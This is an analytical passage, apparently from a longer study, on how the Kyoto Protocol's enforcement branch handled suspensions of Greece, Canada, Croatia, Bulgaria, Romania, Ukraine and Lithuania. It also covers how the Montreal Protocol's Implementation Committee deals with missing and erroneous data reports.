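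The reviewers' objections concerned the handover. According to the Kyoto Protocol Compliance Committee's *Final Decision* (2008), they could not tell how responsibilities were divided between the bodies involved, or whether the old contractor had passed on its knowledge to the new team. They also could not judge the new team's competence, because they had no opportunity to meet its staff. Their report listed three matters as unresolved: the upkeep of institutional arrangements, the technical competence of the staff, and the capacity to produce inventories on time.

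Evidence supported the last of these concerns. Greece's inventory for 2005 was due on 15 April 2007, but the government submitted it on 23 November. At the hearing, the branch noted the delay. It based its decision on a breach of the guidelines for national systems, not on the six-week limit for late inventories. The late inventory was one of several signs that something was wrong.

The branch invited four specialists, from Ghana, Switzerland, Finland and Moldova, to advise it. Two of them had been on the team that reviewed Greece, so they could give the branch direct knowledge of the case, but they were also commenting on their own work. The branch's questions included what "capacity for timely performance" meant, how to measure it, and how other countries ensured it. The branch's members were evidently still working out the standard they were about to apply.

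Greece sent its deputy environment minister to the hearing in Bonn on 4 and 5 March 2008. Its delegation described new staff arrangements and a clearer division of work. The branch acknowledged the progress but adopted a preliminary finding of non-compliance by consensus on 6 March. The members concluded that Greece had been in breach when the reviewers finished their report, and that they didn't have enough information to say that Greece had since resolved the problem. They agreed with advice that reviewers would have to visit Greece again and examine an inventory produced by the new system.

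### Why a punctual inventory was not enough

Greece replied on 8 April. It had already sent the secretariat its next inventory, due on 15 April, and its main argument was that this showed competent staff, a working new system and the ability to meet a deadline. The observatory had also finished transferring its knowledge, with a seminar for the ministry and the university's inventory team. Greece (2008) added that it was on course to meet its emission target and that its inventory work was part of a wider European Union system that had passed its own review.

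It also objected to the demand for another visit. The branch had to decide soon after receiving the reply, and no visit could take place that quickly. Greece therefore could not meet this demand before the decision, however good its new system was. The branch has a general power to extend deadlines, but the expedited rules give priority to the dates for its own decisions, so it is unclear how much that power could have helped.

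Greece said the branch had also overlooked some of the advice it received. William Kojo Agyemang-Bonsu, the Ghanaian expert, had not been on the review team. He told the members that the new system should be able to produce a reliable inventory, but the preliminary finding does not mention his opinion.

Greece's hardest argument to answer was that reviewers had treated other countries more leniently. In those countries' review reports, Greece found national systems with too few staff, unfinished legal arrangements, missing quality checks or severe inventory problems. One state, it said, had no documented procedures for planning and preparing an inventory. Reviewers had accepted late improvements in these cases, sometimes on the evidence of draft regulations alone, and had not listed a question of implementation. Greece said that at the March meeting the secretariat could not assure the branch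 that review teams used a consistent approach, and the reviewers who attended did not know how other teams had assessed similar problems.

The branch met again on 16 and 17 April and confirmed its finding. It held that the timely inventory "by itself does not demonstrate compliance". This is reasonable, because the original objection was that Greece had no clear arrangements for changes such as the university's contract ending or an important official leaving. Submitting one inventory on time didn't show that the ministry could produce the next one after such a change, and Greece's April letter described a completed handover without explaining how it would manage another. Reviewers had also yet to check whether the inventory's figures were sound.

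On the comparison with other countries, the branch said only that Greece had received a thorough and comprehensive technical review. It did not compare the Greek report with any other. But at the same April meeting it noted the importance of consistent reviews and decided to raise the matter with the full committee. So the members thought the complaint deserved attention but didn't treat it as a defence.

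They also did not mention good faith. The decision describes the change of contractor without blaming anyone and does not discuss the cause, type, degree or frequency of the breach. The branch declared Greece non-compliant, gave it three months to submit a plan, and suspended its eligibility immediately. Carbon News' *UN watchdog bans ‘shamed’ Greeks from carbon trading* (2008) reported that Greece was the first country to lose the right to trade carbon credits under Kyoto.

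### The vote against

Eight members voted for the final decision and one, René Lefeber, voted against it. He had joined the consensus on the preliminary finding six weeks earlier. Lefeber was a legal counsel at the Dutch foreign ministry and a professor of international environmental law in Amsterdam, according to the article he later wrote with Sebastian Oberthür, the branch's chair, who voted in favour.

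Neither the decision nor the committee's annual report gives his reasons. Greece's letter and inventory were new since March, and he may have found them persuasive. He may also have agreed with Greece that the branch was asking for something impossible in the time available, or have objected to some of the wording. In October 2008 the branch agreed that dissenting members could in future have an explanation published with the meeting report. That was too late for the Greek decision, which was the only recorded vote in the case that year to divide the branch.

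### Plan, visit and reinstatement

Greece submitted its plan on 16 July 2008, a day before the deadline. The branch did not assess it until its meeting of 6 and 7 October, when it rejected the plan for containing too little information on the causes of the problem, the remedies, the timetable and how Greece would manage future handovers. It asked for a revised version that dealt with each point explicitly.

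The branch also drew lessons from the case, and the committee proposed new procedural rules. A plan would need a separate section for each required element, and the branch would have to try to assess it within four weeks, compared with the almost twelve weeks that the Greek plan had waited.

Reviewers visited Greece, discussed every aspect of the national system with the relevant staff, and found that it was performing its functions. The old contractor had handed over its information and data, and the new inventory was considerably better than earlier ones. The reviewers published their report on 17 October and raised no question of implementation.

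Their report also described how Greece would cope with another change of staff or contractor, according to the Kyoto Protocol Compliance Committee's *Decision under Paragraph 2 of Section X* (2008). Ministry staff would stay involved throughout the university's five-year contract, and the university would help them build their own knowledge. The ministry had named alternates to cover departures from its climate team. It would also keep the archive of inventory information itself, so the government would still have the records if a contractor left.

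On 27 October Greece submitted a revised plan and asked for its eligibility back. The branch restored it by consensus on 13 November, with Lefeber taking part. The suspension had lasted 210 days. Most of that time passed before the reviewers' report was ready, so the rejected plan probably delayed reinstatement by a few weeks at most. The start and end of the suspension depended largely on the review teams' two reports, one critical and one favourable.

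### Canada's registry

Canada's case, the second on the UNFCCC's list, began three days before the final decision on Greece. It concerned the country's registry for Kyoto units. Canada had no registry when reviewers visited, and still had none connected to the international transaction log when they published their report on 11 April 2008.

The government blamed its procurement procedures. It had started them only on 5 July 2007, almost four months after submitting its initial report, and after announcing a new national plan on emissions and air pollution.

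The branch decided on 2 May to proceed, again under the expedited timetable, and held a hearing on 14 June. By then Canada had set up a registry, and on 12 June the secretariat published an independent assessment of it. The assessors found adequate procedures for transactions, security and data recovery, along with some minor limitations that Canada had to correct before the registry began handling real transactions, which Canada expected to happen around the end of the year.

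The next day the branch decided by consensus not to proceed further. It concluded that Canada had been in non-compliance on the date of the review report, but that there was now "a sufficient factual basis to avert a finding of non-compliance". Canada received no formal declaration, did not have to submit a plan, and kept its eligibility.

Canada still objected, and in a letter of 11 July it asked the branch to delete the sentence about Canada's past non-compliance. Decision 27/CMP.1 makes the branch responsible for determining whether a state "is not in compliance", in the present tense. Canada argued that the state of its registry in April was therefore outside the branch's mandate and irrelevant to a decision made in June. It proposed saying instead that the registry had "raised a question of implementation" that was now resolved.

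The chair's office replied that the case was closed and that Canada could have its letter printed in the annual report. The committee printed the letter there, along with the decision, and left the disputed sentence unchanged.

Canada's reading is plausible on consequences, since the branch cannot suspend a state for a problem that no longer exists. It is weaker as an objection to the reasoning, because the branch must give reasons for its decisions and could hardly explain why the registry no longer raised a problem without saying what the problem had been. The sentence recording the past breach also had a practical use, because if the branch could never record one, a state could ignore a requirement until the week of its hearing and leave with a clean record.

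### Did the branch treat the two states alike?

In both cases, the branch asked whether the state was in breach when the reviewers reported and whether it had since fixed the problem. It found that both countries had been in breach. It had enough evidence that Canada had fixed the problem, but not that Greece had. In that sense, the outcomes are consistent.

Much of the difference came from what each state had to prove. Assessors can use documents and standardised tests to check a registry against a technical standard. A national system consists largely of people and working relationships, and its weaknesses may appear only when somebody leaves. A mistake about Canada would also have been easier to catch, because its registry had to connect to the transaction log before it could handle any units. If the branch had cleared Greece too soon, the error might have stayed hidden until the next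 change of contractor, and by then other states could have been trading on the basis of poor figures.

But the timetable put Greece at a disadvantage. The expedited procedure allows about 14 weeks, and the reviewers' report on their second visit appeared exactly six months after the final decision. A state can repair a software problem and obtain an independent assessment while its case is running, but it may repair an organisational problem just as quickly and still lose its eligibility because nobody can confirm the repair in time. Greece may have been in this position in April. The later review found the system working in the autumn, but that doesn't establish that it was already sound in the spring.

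Canada got the better outcome even though Greece had a stronger excuse. Greece's difficulties arose during a reorganisation, while Canada had started buying its registry late and offered little explanation beyond procurement rules and a new policy. The branch did not compare the two states' motives or efforts, and paragraph 4 did not require it to.

Greece's comparison with the countries whose reviewers had raised no question is harder to dismiss. Those countries never came before the branch, so it had no chance to judge them. In October 2008, when Greece had been suspended for almost six months, the full committee said it was worried about inconsistent reviews and a shortage of available experts, and warned that these problems could seriously compromise the reviews its own cases depended on.

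## The other Kyoto cases, from Croatia to Kazakhstan

Croatia was the next state after Greece to lose its eligibility, in November 2009, because of how it calculated its base-year emissions rather than any fault in its inventory system. It wanted to add 3.5 million tonnes (Mt) to the base-year figure, as governments had allowed it to do under the Convention, Kyoto's parent treaty. The enforcement branch held that this permission did not carry over to Kyoto. Between June 2010 and December 2011, the branch also suspended Bulgaria, Romania, Ukraine and Lithuania, each because of a defective national system.

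The table gives the dates of these suspensions, with Greece included for comparison.

| State | Question reached the committee | Preliminary finding | Suspension | Reinstatement | Days suspended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 31 December 2007 | 6 March 2008 | 17 April 2008 | 13 November 2008 | 210 |
| Croatia | By 28 August 2009 | 13 October 2009 | 26 November 2009 | 8 February 2012 | 804 |
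| Bulgaria | 10 March 2010 | 12 May 2010 | 28 June 2010 | 4 February 2011 | 221 |
| Romania | 12 May 2011 | 8 July 2011 | 27 August 2011 | 13 July 2012 | 321 |
| Ukraine | 6 June 2011 | 25 August 2011 | 12 October 2011 | 9 March 2012 | 149 |
| Lithuania | 8 September 2011 | 17 November 2011 | 21 December 2011 | 24 October 2012 | 308 |

### Croatia's extra 3.5 million tonnes

Croatia's base year was 1990, when it was still part of Yugoslavia, which had a single electricity system. Planners built coal-fired power stations near coal mines, and none of the mines was in Croatia. By Croatia's own account, reproduced in UNFCCC's *Appeal by Croatia against a final decision of the enforcement branch* (2010), it had to invest in power stations in other republics. Fossil-fuelled plants on its own territory supplied only 27 per cent of the electricity it used in 1990. After the break-up, emissions from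 power stations elsewhere in Yugoslavia belonged to other countries' inventories. Croatia argued that a limit based on its 1990 emissions would hold it to the electricity demand of 1974.

In November 2006 the Convention's members accepted that Croatia had a problem and let it add 3.5 Mt to the 31.7 Mt of emissions it had reported for 1990. Their decision, 7/CP.12, says the addition is for establishing the base year for Croatia's commitments under the Convention and does not mention Kyoto.

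Croatia included the extra tonnes in its initial report under Kyoto, submitted in August 2008. Its target was a cut of 5 per cent, so the addition would have raised its assigned amount for the five years by 3.5 × 0.95 × 5, or about 16.6 Mt. The reviewers did not accept this. They listed one question of implementation about the assigned amount and a second, which depended on the first, about the commitment period reserve, a rule that limits how many of its units a state can sell.

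The branch started with Kyoto's text, which let four formerly communist states keep the alternative base years they had already received under the Convention. Others could ask to use a historical year other than 1990, but Kyoto's own members had to accept the request. Croatia wanted to keep 1990 and add emissions from outside its borders, which the text did not provide for. The branch also held that the Convention's assembly and Kyoto's assembly were separate bodies, so a decision by one did not bind the other, even though every Kyoto member also belonged to the Convention.

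Croatia replied that Kyoto had grown out of the Convention and that the two should be read together. Its best argument was that 7/CP.12 would be meaningless if it did not apply to Kyoto. Governments adopted the decision after Kyoto had entered into force but before Croatia ratified it, and Croatia called the decision a precondition for ratifying. Kyoto was also the treaty that gave Croatia a binding emissions limit, so it is hard to see what else the extra tonnes were for.

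Croatia also complained of unequal treatment and named six states that had benefited from decisions under the Convention. Bulgaria, Hungary, Poland and Romania are weak comparisons, because Kyoto's text refers to the decision that gave them their base years. Slovenia is a closer one. A separate decision under the Convention allowed it to use 1986, and Croatia said that nobody had required Kyoto's members to confirm that decision. But Slovenia had at least chosen a real historical year. The branch declined to compare the cases, saying that the decisions on Slovenia and Iceland were not before it and that it had no mandate to judge whether reviewers treated states equally.

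Croatia appealed on 14 January 2010. It also refused to submit the plan due in March, although the branch's decision remained in force during the appeal. The appeal was unlikely to succeed, because it had to rest on due process and much of Croatia's argument was about how to interpret the treaty. The branch had twice suggested that Croatia take the underlying issue to Kyoto's members, who could have dealt with the extra tonnes directly.

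Kyoto's members discussed the appeal in Cancún in late 2010 but did not finish, and Croatia withdrew it on 4 August 2011, so they never ruled on it. Later that month Croatia asked for its eligibility back, and in November it submitted a plan. The main remedy was to withdraw its objections to the reviewers' conclusions on both questions, as recorded in the Climate Litigation Database's *Non-compliance Procedure of Croatia under the Kyoto Protocol*. The branch restored Croatia's eligibility on 8 February 2012.

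Croatia's suspension was by far the longest, and most of that time resulted from its decision to contest the case. Croatia had shown the reviewers both the addition and its legal basis, so they did not have to uncover it. Better staff or another inspection would not have resolved the case, because the parties disagreed about what the rule allowed. Yet Croatia faced the same declaration, plan and suspension as a state that could not produce a reliable inventory.

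### Bulgaria

Reviewers visited Bulgaria in the autumn of 2009 and found that its institutions and staff lacked the capacity to plan, prepare and manage an inventory. They judged the 2009 submission deficient on all five UNFCCC criteria: transparency, consistency, comparability, completeness and accuracy. Earlier review teams had called for substantial improvements, but Bulgaria had not carried out many of their recommendations.

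Bulgaria did not deny the problem. At its hearing in May 2010 it said it had lacked money and staff, and it presented a work plan that it had first sent in November 2009, before the Kyoto Protocol Compliance Committee received the case. The committee was "impressed by the willingness and commitment shown" but wanted another visit and an inventory produced by the improved system. Experts advised that significant improvements would not show until the review of the 2011 submission. Bulgaria asked the committee's enforcement branch to remove or revise the sentence containing this advice. The branch refused, adding that the advice did not stop Bulgaria from requesting reinstatement whenever it saw fit.

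In its comments on the final decision, Bulgaria (2010) objected, much as Greece had, that the expedited procedure did not give states an adequate chance to prove their progress. Bulgaria wanted more time between the preliminary finding and the final decision.

The experts' forecast was too pessimistic. An ordinance formalising roles in the national system came into force on 21 September 2010, and reviewers arrived two weeks later. They found the new arrangements fully operational and concluded that Bulgaria had the capacity to prepare its inventories every year. They raised no question of implementation, an outcome that came a year earlier than the experts had thought likely.

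Some members of the branch were not convinced. Bulgaria had resubmitted parts of its inventory before, during and after the visit, and the many recalculations had left its written report inconsistent with its tables. It also relied heavily on consultants with short-term contracts. In February 2011, the two lead reviewers told the branch that the corrections showed Bulgaria's system could respond quickly, and that the contracts would be adequate if they continued. Bulgaria said it would hire the same consultants for another two years. The branch reinstated Bulgaria the same day, although some of the measures in its plan were unfinished.

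According to the Kyoto Protocol Compliance Committee, the review report did not clearly explain why the remaining problems had not led to a new question of implementation. Reviewers who read the rule differently could reach different conclusions about the same problem. Greece had complained of this inconsistency in 2008, when it counted against Greece, but it may have helped Bulgaria.

### Romania

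Romania's main difficulty was accounting for its forests. Under Kyoto, a state that claims credit for forest management must identify the land and account for the carbon in several "pools", such as living wood, dead wood and soil. It may leave out a pool only if it can show that the pool is not a net source of emissions. Romania claimed that forest management offset 23.4 per cent of its national emissions, so an error could matter a great deal. The reviewers found that Romania's method did not suit the country's circumstances and that it had left out several pools.

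Romania had also used methods that were too simple for most of its key categories, and it had not estimated many smaller sources even though methods for them existed. It had not documented its assumptions well, and the reviewers could not tell how far it had carried out its own quality checks. Previous teams had asked for improvements in every review since the initial one.

The government responded with corrective measures, including more staff and five studies to fill the gaps in its data. The experts thought the studies might solve the problems but had too little information about their design to be sure. Romania also argued that the review had violated due process, equal treatment and proportionality, and asked the branch either to drop the case or to send it to the facilitative branch.

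The branch refused both requests. On proportionality, the Kyoto Protocol Compliance Committee said that the procedure already dealt with the cause, type, degree and frequency of a breach by "applying different consequences to different categories of non-compliance". In other words, the drafters had weighed these factors when they wrote the rules, so the members did not have to weigh them again for each state. In practice, the branch thought it had little discretion, and it would suspend a state with a defective national system whatever the state said about its efforts or budget.

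The enforcement branch was just as strict about referring cases to the facilitative branch. It considered referral inappropriate while a state had unresolved problems with a mandatory part of its national system, and it gave Ukraine and Lithuania the same answer. States with weak institutions were the most likely to need advice and money, but this interpretation kept their cases from the branch responsible for arranging help.

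Reviewers visited Romania from 26 September 2011, a month after the suspension. They found a better account of changes in land use, estimates for more of the carbon pools, and evidence that the remaining pools had not been net sources in 2009. The inventory was now largely in line with the IPCC's methods, though its documentation and quality checks still needed work. The Kyoto Protocol Compliance Committee's *Decision under paragraph 2 of section X concerning the request for reinstatement* (2012) accepted the experts' view that Romania's ability to produce missing data during the visit was a sign of a working system. Romania too regained its eligibility before it had completed its plan.

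### Ukraine, suspended during an inspection

Reviewers of Ukraine's report found some of the same faults and several others. The country could not collect enough data on its energy use and industry, and it had been slow to answer questions and to open its archive. The worst faults were in its land-use data. Ukraine could not consistently identify the areas where it claimed forestry and land-use activities, and figures for some carbon pools were missing.

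Ukraine blamed the economic crisis for delays in paying for research. It said it had entered "not estimated" for many sources because it had put its limited resources into others, and that a misunderstanding had held up some confidential information. The money was now available, four research projects were under way, and the next inventory had far fewer gaps.

Ukraine's strongest point was about timing. Reviewers were due in the country from 10 to 15 October 2011, and the branch had scheduled its final decision for 11 and 12 October. Ukraine asked for a delay because the officials who would defend it in Bonn were also needed for the visit. The branch voted electronically on postponing its meeting but did not reach the required majorities. It suspended Ukraine on 12 October, during the inspection.

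The Kyoto Protocol Compliance Committee later quoted the reviewers' conclusion that Ukraine's national system performed its functions, as Ukraine had demonstrated during the week of the inspection. The branch could not have known this on 12 October, because the reviewers published their report only in January. Waiting for it would have meant extending Ukraine's access to trading for about three months based on promises. Even so, the suspension was a response to an inventory that reviewers had examined more than a year earlier, and it is hard to see it as a response to the state of Ukraine's system that week.

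The Kyoto Protocol Compliance Committee required states to be punctual but was not always punctual itself. Its 2011 report notes that the branch adopted its preliminary finding on Ukraine late because it could not assemble enough members. Of 38 reviews of that year's inventories, 18 overran the one-year limit, some by more than five months. The secretariat attributed much of the delay to long exchanges between certain states and their reviewers.

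Ukraine complained that its review had been slow, and argued that the case should cover only the problems it understood the reviewers to have listed. The Kyoto Protocol Compliance Committee answered that it had no mandate to decide whether reviewers had followed their guidelines. Croatia and Romania received similar answers. A state could comment on a draft review report, but once the report was final, no part of the compliance procedure would examine how the reviewers had conducted the review.

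Ukraine was reinstated in March 2012 after 149 days, the shortest of the six suspensions. It had used alternative data sources to fill the gaps in its land records. The digital mapping database meant to replace them would not be fully available until the 2013 submission, but the experts said the rules did not require it before the end of the commitment period.

### Lithuania's two attempts

Lithuania's failures resembled Romania's and Ukraine's. InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental treaties, lists poor estimation methods, inadequate archiving and an inability to prepare the required information on land use and forestry. The Kyoto Protocol Compliance Committee's *最后决定* (2011), the Chinese text of the final decision, records Lithuania's reply that it had begun to overhaul its reporting system in early 2010 and had used the new one since 2011. Lithuania also said that the reviewers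 of its 2011 inventory considered the potential problems they had found to be resolved. The committee's enforcement branch still confirmed its finding in December 2011.

Lithuania's first request for reinstatement failed. By July 2012 reviewers thought the system was generally working, but the Kyoto Protocol Compliance Committee noted that Lithuania's archiving and its identification of land parcels did not fully meet the rules. The branch wanted a country visit alongside a review of the 2012 inventory. The remaining problem would normally have triggered another expedited case, but at Lithuania's request the committee postponed that until it had the report on the visit. The committee issued its *Decision under paragraph 2 of section X concerning reinstatement* (2012) on 24 October.

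The branch dealt with Lithuania's first request a day after reinstating Romania, at the same meeting. Romania also had unfinished work, but its reviewers had visited and considered every mandatory requirement met, while Lithuania still had one outstanding. The comparison shows that the branch would restore a state whose inventory needed improvement, provided that reviewers classed the remaining improvements as recommendations.

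### What the repairs had in common

Three of the four national-system cases involved weak land-use data, and at least three involved shortages of money or staff. Bulgaria and Ukraine mentioned money, while Romania promised a significant increase in staff and admitted to "technical, institutional and organisational barriers". Land use is a hard part of an inventory for a small office because, while a power company keeps records of the coal it buys, somebody has to reconstruct decades of changes in forests and fields from maps, surveys and old registers.

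These shortages were not new when the branch took up the cases. Reviewers had been telling Bulgaria, Romania and Ukraine what to fix since their initial reports. The decisions do not say whether the governments could not afford the fixes or had given them low priority. Ukraine's explanation suggests some of both, since the government chose which sources to leave out but did so because it was short of money.

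The fixes were fairly ordinary. Bulgaria put responsibilities into law and hired consultants, Romania commissioned studies, and Ukraine found substitute sources of data. A state could regain eligibility before finishing its plan. The branch relied on an inspection report with no new question of implementation, followed by advice from people who had taken part in the inspection.

The length of a suspension therefore depended heavily on scheduling. Bulgaria waited 51 days between the end of its review visit and publication of the report, Ukraine 90 and Romania 149. The branch then took 67 days to reinstate Bulgaria, 56 for Ukraine and 137 for Romania. The number of days in the table doesn't measure how bad each system was. Romania's suspension lasted more than twice as long as Ukraine's, yet reviewers inspected the two countries within three weeks of each other and passed both.

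### The cases after 2011

Slovakia's case involved a dispute over adjustments, that is, over whether reviewers should replace an estimate, whereas Croatia's dispute was about which treaty decision applied. Kazakhstan's case also involved adjustments.

Ukraine came before the branch again in 2016 over its end-of-period report, which states used to close their accounts for 2008 to 2012. The problem therefore arose long after the emissions, and the case lasted into 2017. A state can repair its inventory system and still fail to deliver a later report.

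Monaco and Liechtenstein complete the list. Monaco had already been late with its fifth national communication, and the facilitative branch took up that delay without waiting for anyone to raise a question of implementation. Its members later cited the case as an example of how they could advise a state under their general mandate. By then they were also watching Canada and Italy, whose reviews pointed to possible trouble in meeting their commitments. Records from 2011 show that members of this branch, the softer half of Kyoto's procedure, were still debating what they were allowed to do.

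### What suspension cost

UNFCCC's *Informal information note by the secretariat* explains that Kyoto had no financial penalties and that a suspended state kept all its units. The financial effect of losing eligibility therefore depended on whether the state had planned to trade and how prices changed during the suspension.

If a government is suspended when it intends to sell 10 million units at €10 each, and the price has fallen to €7 by the time it is reinstated, the suspension has cost it €30 million. If the price is still €10, the government has lost some time and perhaps a buyer. If the price has risen, it could gain.

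Nobody can complete this sum from the case records, because the decisions on Bulgaria, Romania and Ukraine contain no cancelled contract, quantity or price. Bulgaria wrote of "serious economic and financial consequences" but gave no figure, and it had an obvious reason to stress the harm. Its claim is plausible for a state with surplus units, but it is not evidence of a particular loss.

The countries' behaviour is weaker evidence. Bulgaria asked for reinstatement three days after its reviewers published their report, Ukraine after ten days and Romania after 25. They clearly wanted their eligibility back, but either lost sales or embarrassment at being publicly declared non-compliant could explain the hurry. Croatia, by contrast, went without trading for more than a year and a half while its appeal was pending.

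Croatia's position was unusual because it said it would have no surplus to sell even with the extra 3.5 Mt. Without them, by its own account, its emissions had been above the permitted level since 2005. Suspension therefore threatened its ability to buy units. That threat was not yet urgent in February 2012, because states could keep acquiring units until after the final review of their 2012 emissions. The loss of 16.6 Mt of assigned amount, which came from the branch's reading of the rule, was more lasting because reinstatement did not restore those tonnes.

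All six suspensions in the table also ended before the first commitment period did, so they delayed the countries' access to the market but did not end it permanently. The delay was the greatest threat to sellers that expected prices to fall in the meantime.

Demand for Kyoto units later declined, which reduced the sanction's financial effect in the cases that followed. A state that could not find a buyer lost little when the branch forbade it to sell, and a state with enough units of its own lost little when it could not buy. For such states, only the declaration of non-compliance and the duty to submit a plan still mattered.

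## How the Montreal Protocol's committee handles missing and wrong data

The Montreal Protocol has no expert review teams. The Ozone Secretariat can query a suspicious figure but, unlike Kyoto's reviewers, cannot replace it with its own estimate. If a country's Article 7 data conflict with what it has told the Multilateral Fund, the Secretariat may ask which version is right, but without agreement the Article 7 figure stands. The Secretariat explained this rule in a ten-year review of compliance problems, which UNEP published with the report of the Implementation Committee's meeting in July 2025. A wrong figure therefore usually stays on record until the country corrects it.

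### One figure from query to closure

Countries must report each year's data by 30 September of the following year. The parties encourage them to report by 30 June because the committee's second meeting of the year comes only days before the Meeting of the Parties, and late reports leave the Secretariat little time to check them.

Zambia reported its 2024 HFC figure in May 2025, and the figure then went through every stage of the procedure. The table combines UNEP's reports on two committee meetings, one in October and November 2025 and the other in July 2026. Quantities are in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent.

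| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 30 May 2025 | Zambia reports consumption of 1,166,837 tonnes, against a limit of 699,513 |
| 25 July 2025 | The Secretariat asks for an explanation, and Zambia has three months to reply |
| 8 October 2025 | Zambia blames a typing error and promises an official letter requesting a correction |
| 25 October 2025 | The three months end without the letter |
| 31 October 2025 | Zambia submits new data as the committee meets, but the figure is still over the limit |
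| 1 November 2025 | The committee ends its meeting, having sent the parties a draft decision on Zambia |
| Early November 2025 | The Meeting of the Parties declares Zambia in non-compliance and urges it to explain by 31 March 2026 |
| 24 March 2026 | Zambia reports that it counted some refrigerants twice, and submits a figure within the limit |
| July 2026 | The committee accepts the explanation and closes the case |

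Zambia gave two explanations and three totals for the same year. A typing error cannot have been the whole problem, since the second total was also too high. Double counting was a better explanation, but UNEP's report mentions only one question from a member, and it was about Zambia's 2025 data, not the documents behind the correction. The 2025 data showed Zambia within its limit, but only after Zambia had corrected those too. The committee closed the case with no recorded discussion of why Zambia's first figures had been wrong two years in a row.

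Because countries have three months to reply to the Secretariat, one that reports an excess just before the deadline will normally not face a decision on it until the following year. In autumn 2025 the committee could act on Tajikistan's excess for 2023, because the Secretariat had written about it in July. It could not yet act on a similar excess for 2024, which Tajikistan had reported on 29 September and the Secretariat had queried on 8 October. According to the Secretariat's review, the committee may examine a possible breach up to two years after it happened.

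The committee's recommendations are not binding. Under the procedure, as UNEP reproduces it, the parties decide on further steps "taking into consideration the circumstances of the matter". Kyoto's enforcement branch could not weigh circumstances in this way when it found a defective national system, because suspension was automatic.

The committee also cannot make a government answer. San Marino should have reported by July 2021 that it had a licensing system for HFCs, and five years later it still had not done so. The Secretariat knew its letters were reaching the right address because the official who received them also sent in San Marino's data every year. The committee urged San Marino to send a representative to its next meeting, but a Secretariat official confirmed that the committee could only invite a country, not oblige it to come.

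### Cases that states start themselves

Zambia's case began with a query from the Secretariat. A state can also start a case by complaining about another state. The Secretariat must forward the complaint to that other state within two weeks, and the other state has three months to reply before the file goes to the committee. It may take part in the discussion but not in drafting or adopting the recommendation. The reports of the committee's three meetings in 2025 and 2026 mention no such complaint.

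The third route is for a state to report itself, as Israel did on 30 September 2025. Its consumption of hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) in 2024 was 4.33 tonnes, weighted by the damage they do to the ozone layer, against a limit of 1.60 tonnes. Israel said that the military and hospitals depended on old cooling systems, and did not claim that the number was wrong. It later explained that an emergency order of November 2023 had lifted the import limits for such uses during the war.

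The committee asked for a plan by 31 March 2026 and invited Israel to its next meeting. Israel sent the plan a day early and reported consumption of only 0.47 tonnes for 2025. Because Israel reported itself, the committee took up its case within weeks and Israel had time to prepare the plan. The draft decision that the committee has sent to the parties for November 2026 still says that Israel was in non-compliance for 2024.

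Israel had already exceeded its limit when it reported itself. Other countries had warned beforehand that they would be unable to comply, but the committee had decided to discuss their cases further only if they broke a limit. The Secretariat's review suggested that dealing with such warnings sooner would let countries get help in time and encourage them to be more open about their difficulties.

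### Missing reports

The next table shows how many parties reported on time over ten years. The last column gives the number that had still not reported when the parties adopted their annual decision on missing data or, for 2024, by 31 October 2025.

| Data for | Parties required to report | On time | Share on time | Late, but before the decision or cut-off | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
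| 2015 | 197 | 169 | 85.8% | 26 | 2 |
| 2016 | 197 | 180 | 91.4% | 17 | 0 |
| 2017 | 197 | 190 | 96.4% | 5 | 2 |
| 2018 | 197 | 170 | 86.3% | 27 | 0 |
| 2019 | 198 | 176 | 88.9% | 20 | 2 |
| 2020 | 198 | 180 | 90.9% | 17 | 1 |
| 2021 | 198 | 176 | 88.9% | 18 | 4 |
| 2022 | 198 | 175 | 88.4% | 20 | 3 |
| 2023 | 198 | 163 | 82.3% | 29 | 6 |
| 2024 | 198 | 170 | 85.9% | 24 | 4 |

Parties have not become more punctual over the decade, and the worst year was a recent one. Early reporting also declined, as only 74 parties sent their 2024 data by the end of June 2025, compared with 81 to 133 in each of the ten years the Secretariat reviewed. But nearly all the data arrive eventually. By July 2026 every party had reported for every year up to 2023, and only Armenia had not reported for 2024.

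The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Non-compliance with data reporting obligations* lists decisions on missing data going back to the parties' fourteenth meeting, in 2002. Several of the early decisions concerned countries that had only recently joined the treaty or had not supplied their baseline data.

When a report is late, the Secretariat sends reminders and then asks the government for a reason. If the government still does not respond, the Secretariat takes the matter to the committee. Staff from the Multilateral Fund and its agencies attend the meetings and can tell members what they know about the country, but the committee does not accept this information in place of the government's data.

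A country that reports late can still avoid being named. In the past, the committee left the number of reporting parties open in its draft decision so that countries could report during the meeting. Legal advisers disliked this because it suggested that the parties could reopen the draft for discussion. At its 2025 meeting, the committee therefore chose a fixed cut-off of 31 October, a month after the legal deadline. In its presentation to that meeting, the Secretariat listed 13 countries without 2024 data, including Honduras, Myanmar and Syria. Nine of them reported by the cut-off, so the decision named only Armenia, the Comoros, Iceland, and Sao Tome and Principe.

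A declaration of non-compliance for missing data lasts only until the Secretariat receives the data. Three of the four countries ended theirs by sending in their reports. They did not have to submit a plan or undergo an inspection, as Greece did before it could trade again under Kyoto. This is proportionate for an office that has fallen behind with its paperwork, but it does little to discourage countries from reporting late again. Iceland was also on the previous year's list, for its 2023 data, and both times the committee noted "with appreciation" that the figures had arrived. Over the ten years the Secretariat reviewed, the committee never asked a country to send someone to explain why its data were late.

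A blank cell in a country's report may mean zero, or it may mean that nobody collected the figure. More than 70 parties left blanks in 2012, but only eight did so in their forms for 2024, partly because an online system makes users confirm that a blank means zero. All eight told the Secretariat that they had meant zero, as every other country with blank cells had done over the previous decade. The Secretariat accepts these answers, although some countries take months to send them.

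Countries also used to submit figures that they called provisional. In May 2025 Côte d'Ivoire submitted its overdue 2023 HFC data as provisional, pending the results of a survey. When the Secretariat told it that the committee would have to review the submission, it withdrew the data and remained in non-compliance. It resubmitted the figures before the committee's next meeting. In July 2025 the committee decided to stop recognising provisional data. Nobody can judge compliance from figures that a government may still change, and a country with a provisional baseline could revise it without providing the evidence that the parties normally require.

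### Apparent excesses

When a figure is above the limit, the Secretariat first checks whether the treaty allows the excess. Some uses don't count towards the limits, such as laboratory work and the fumigation of goods before shipment. The limits also exclude feedstock, which means chemicals that other factories will use up as raw material.

Stockpiling can also explain an excess. A factory may produce a substance in December and export or destroy it the following year, so the figure is correct but looks like a breach in the year of production. For 2024, the European Union, France and Spain reported unintended production that they planned to destroy. Israel reported excess production of methyl bromide, a fumigant, intended for export as feedstock in future years. The Secretariat lists such cases separately, and the committee took note of them without opening proceedings. Only later reports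 can confirm that a country exported or destroyed the substance as planned.

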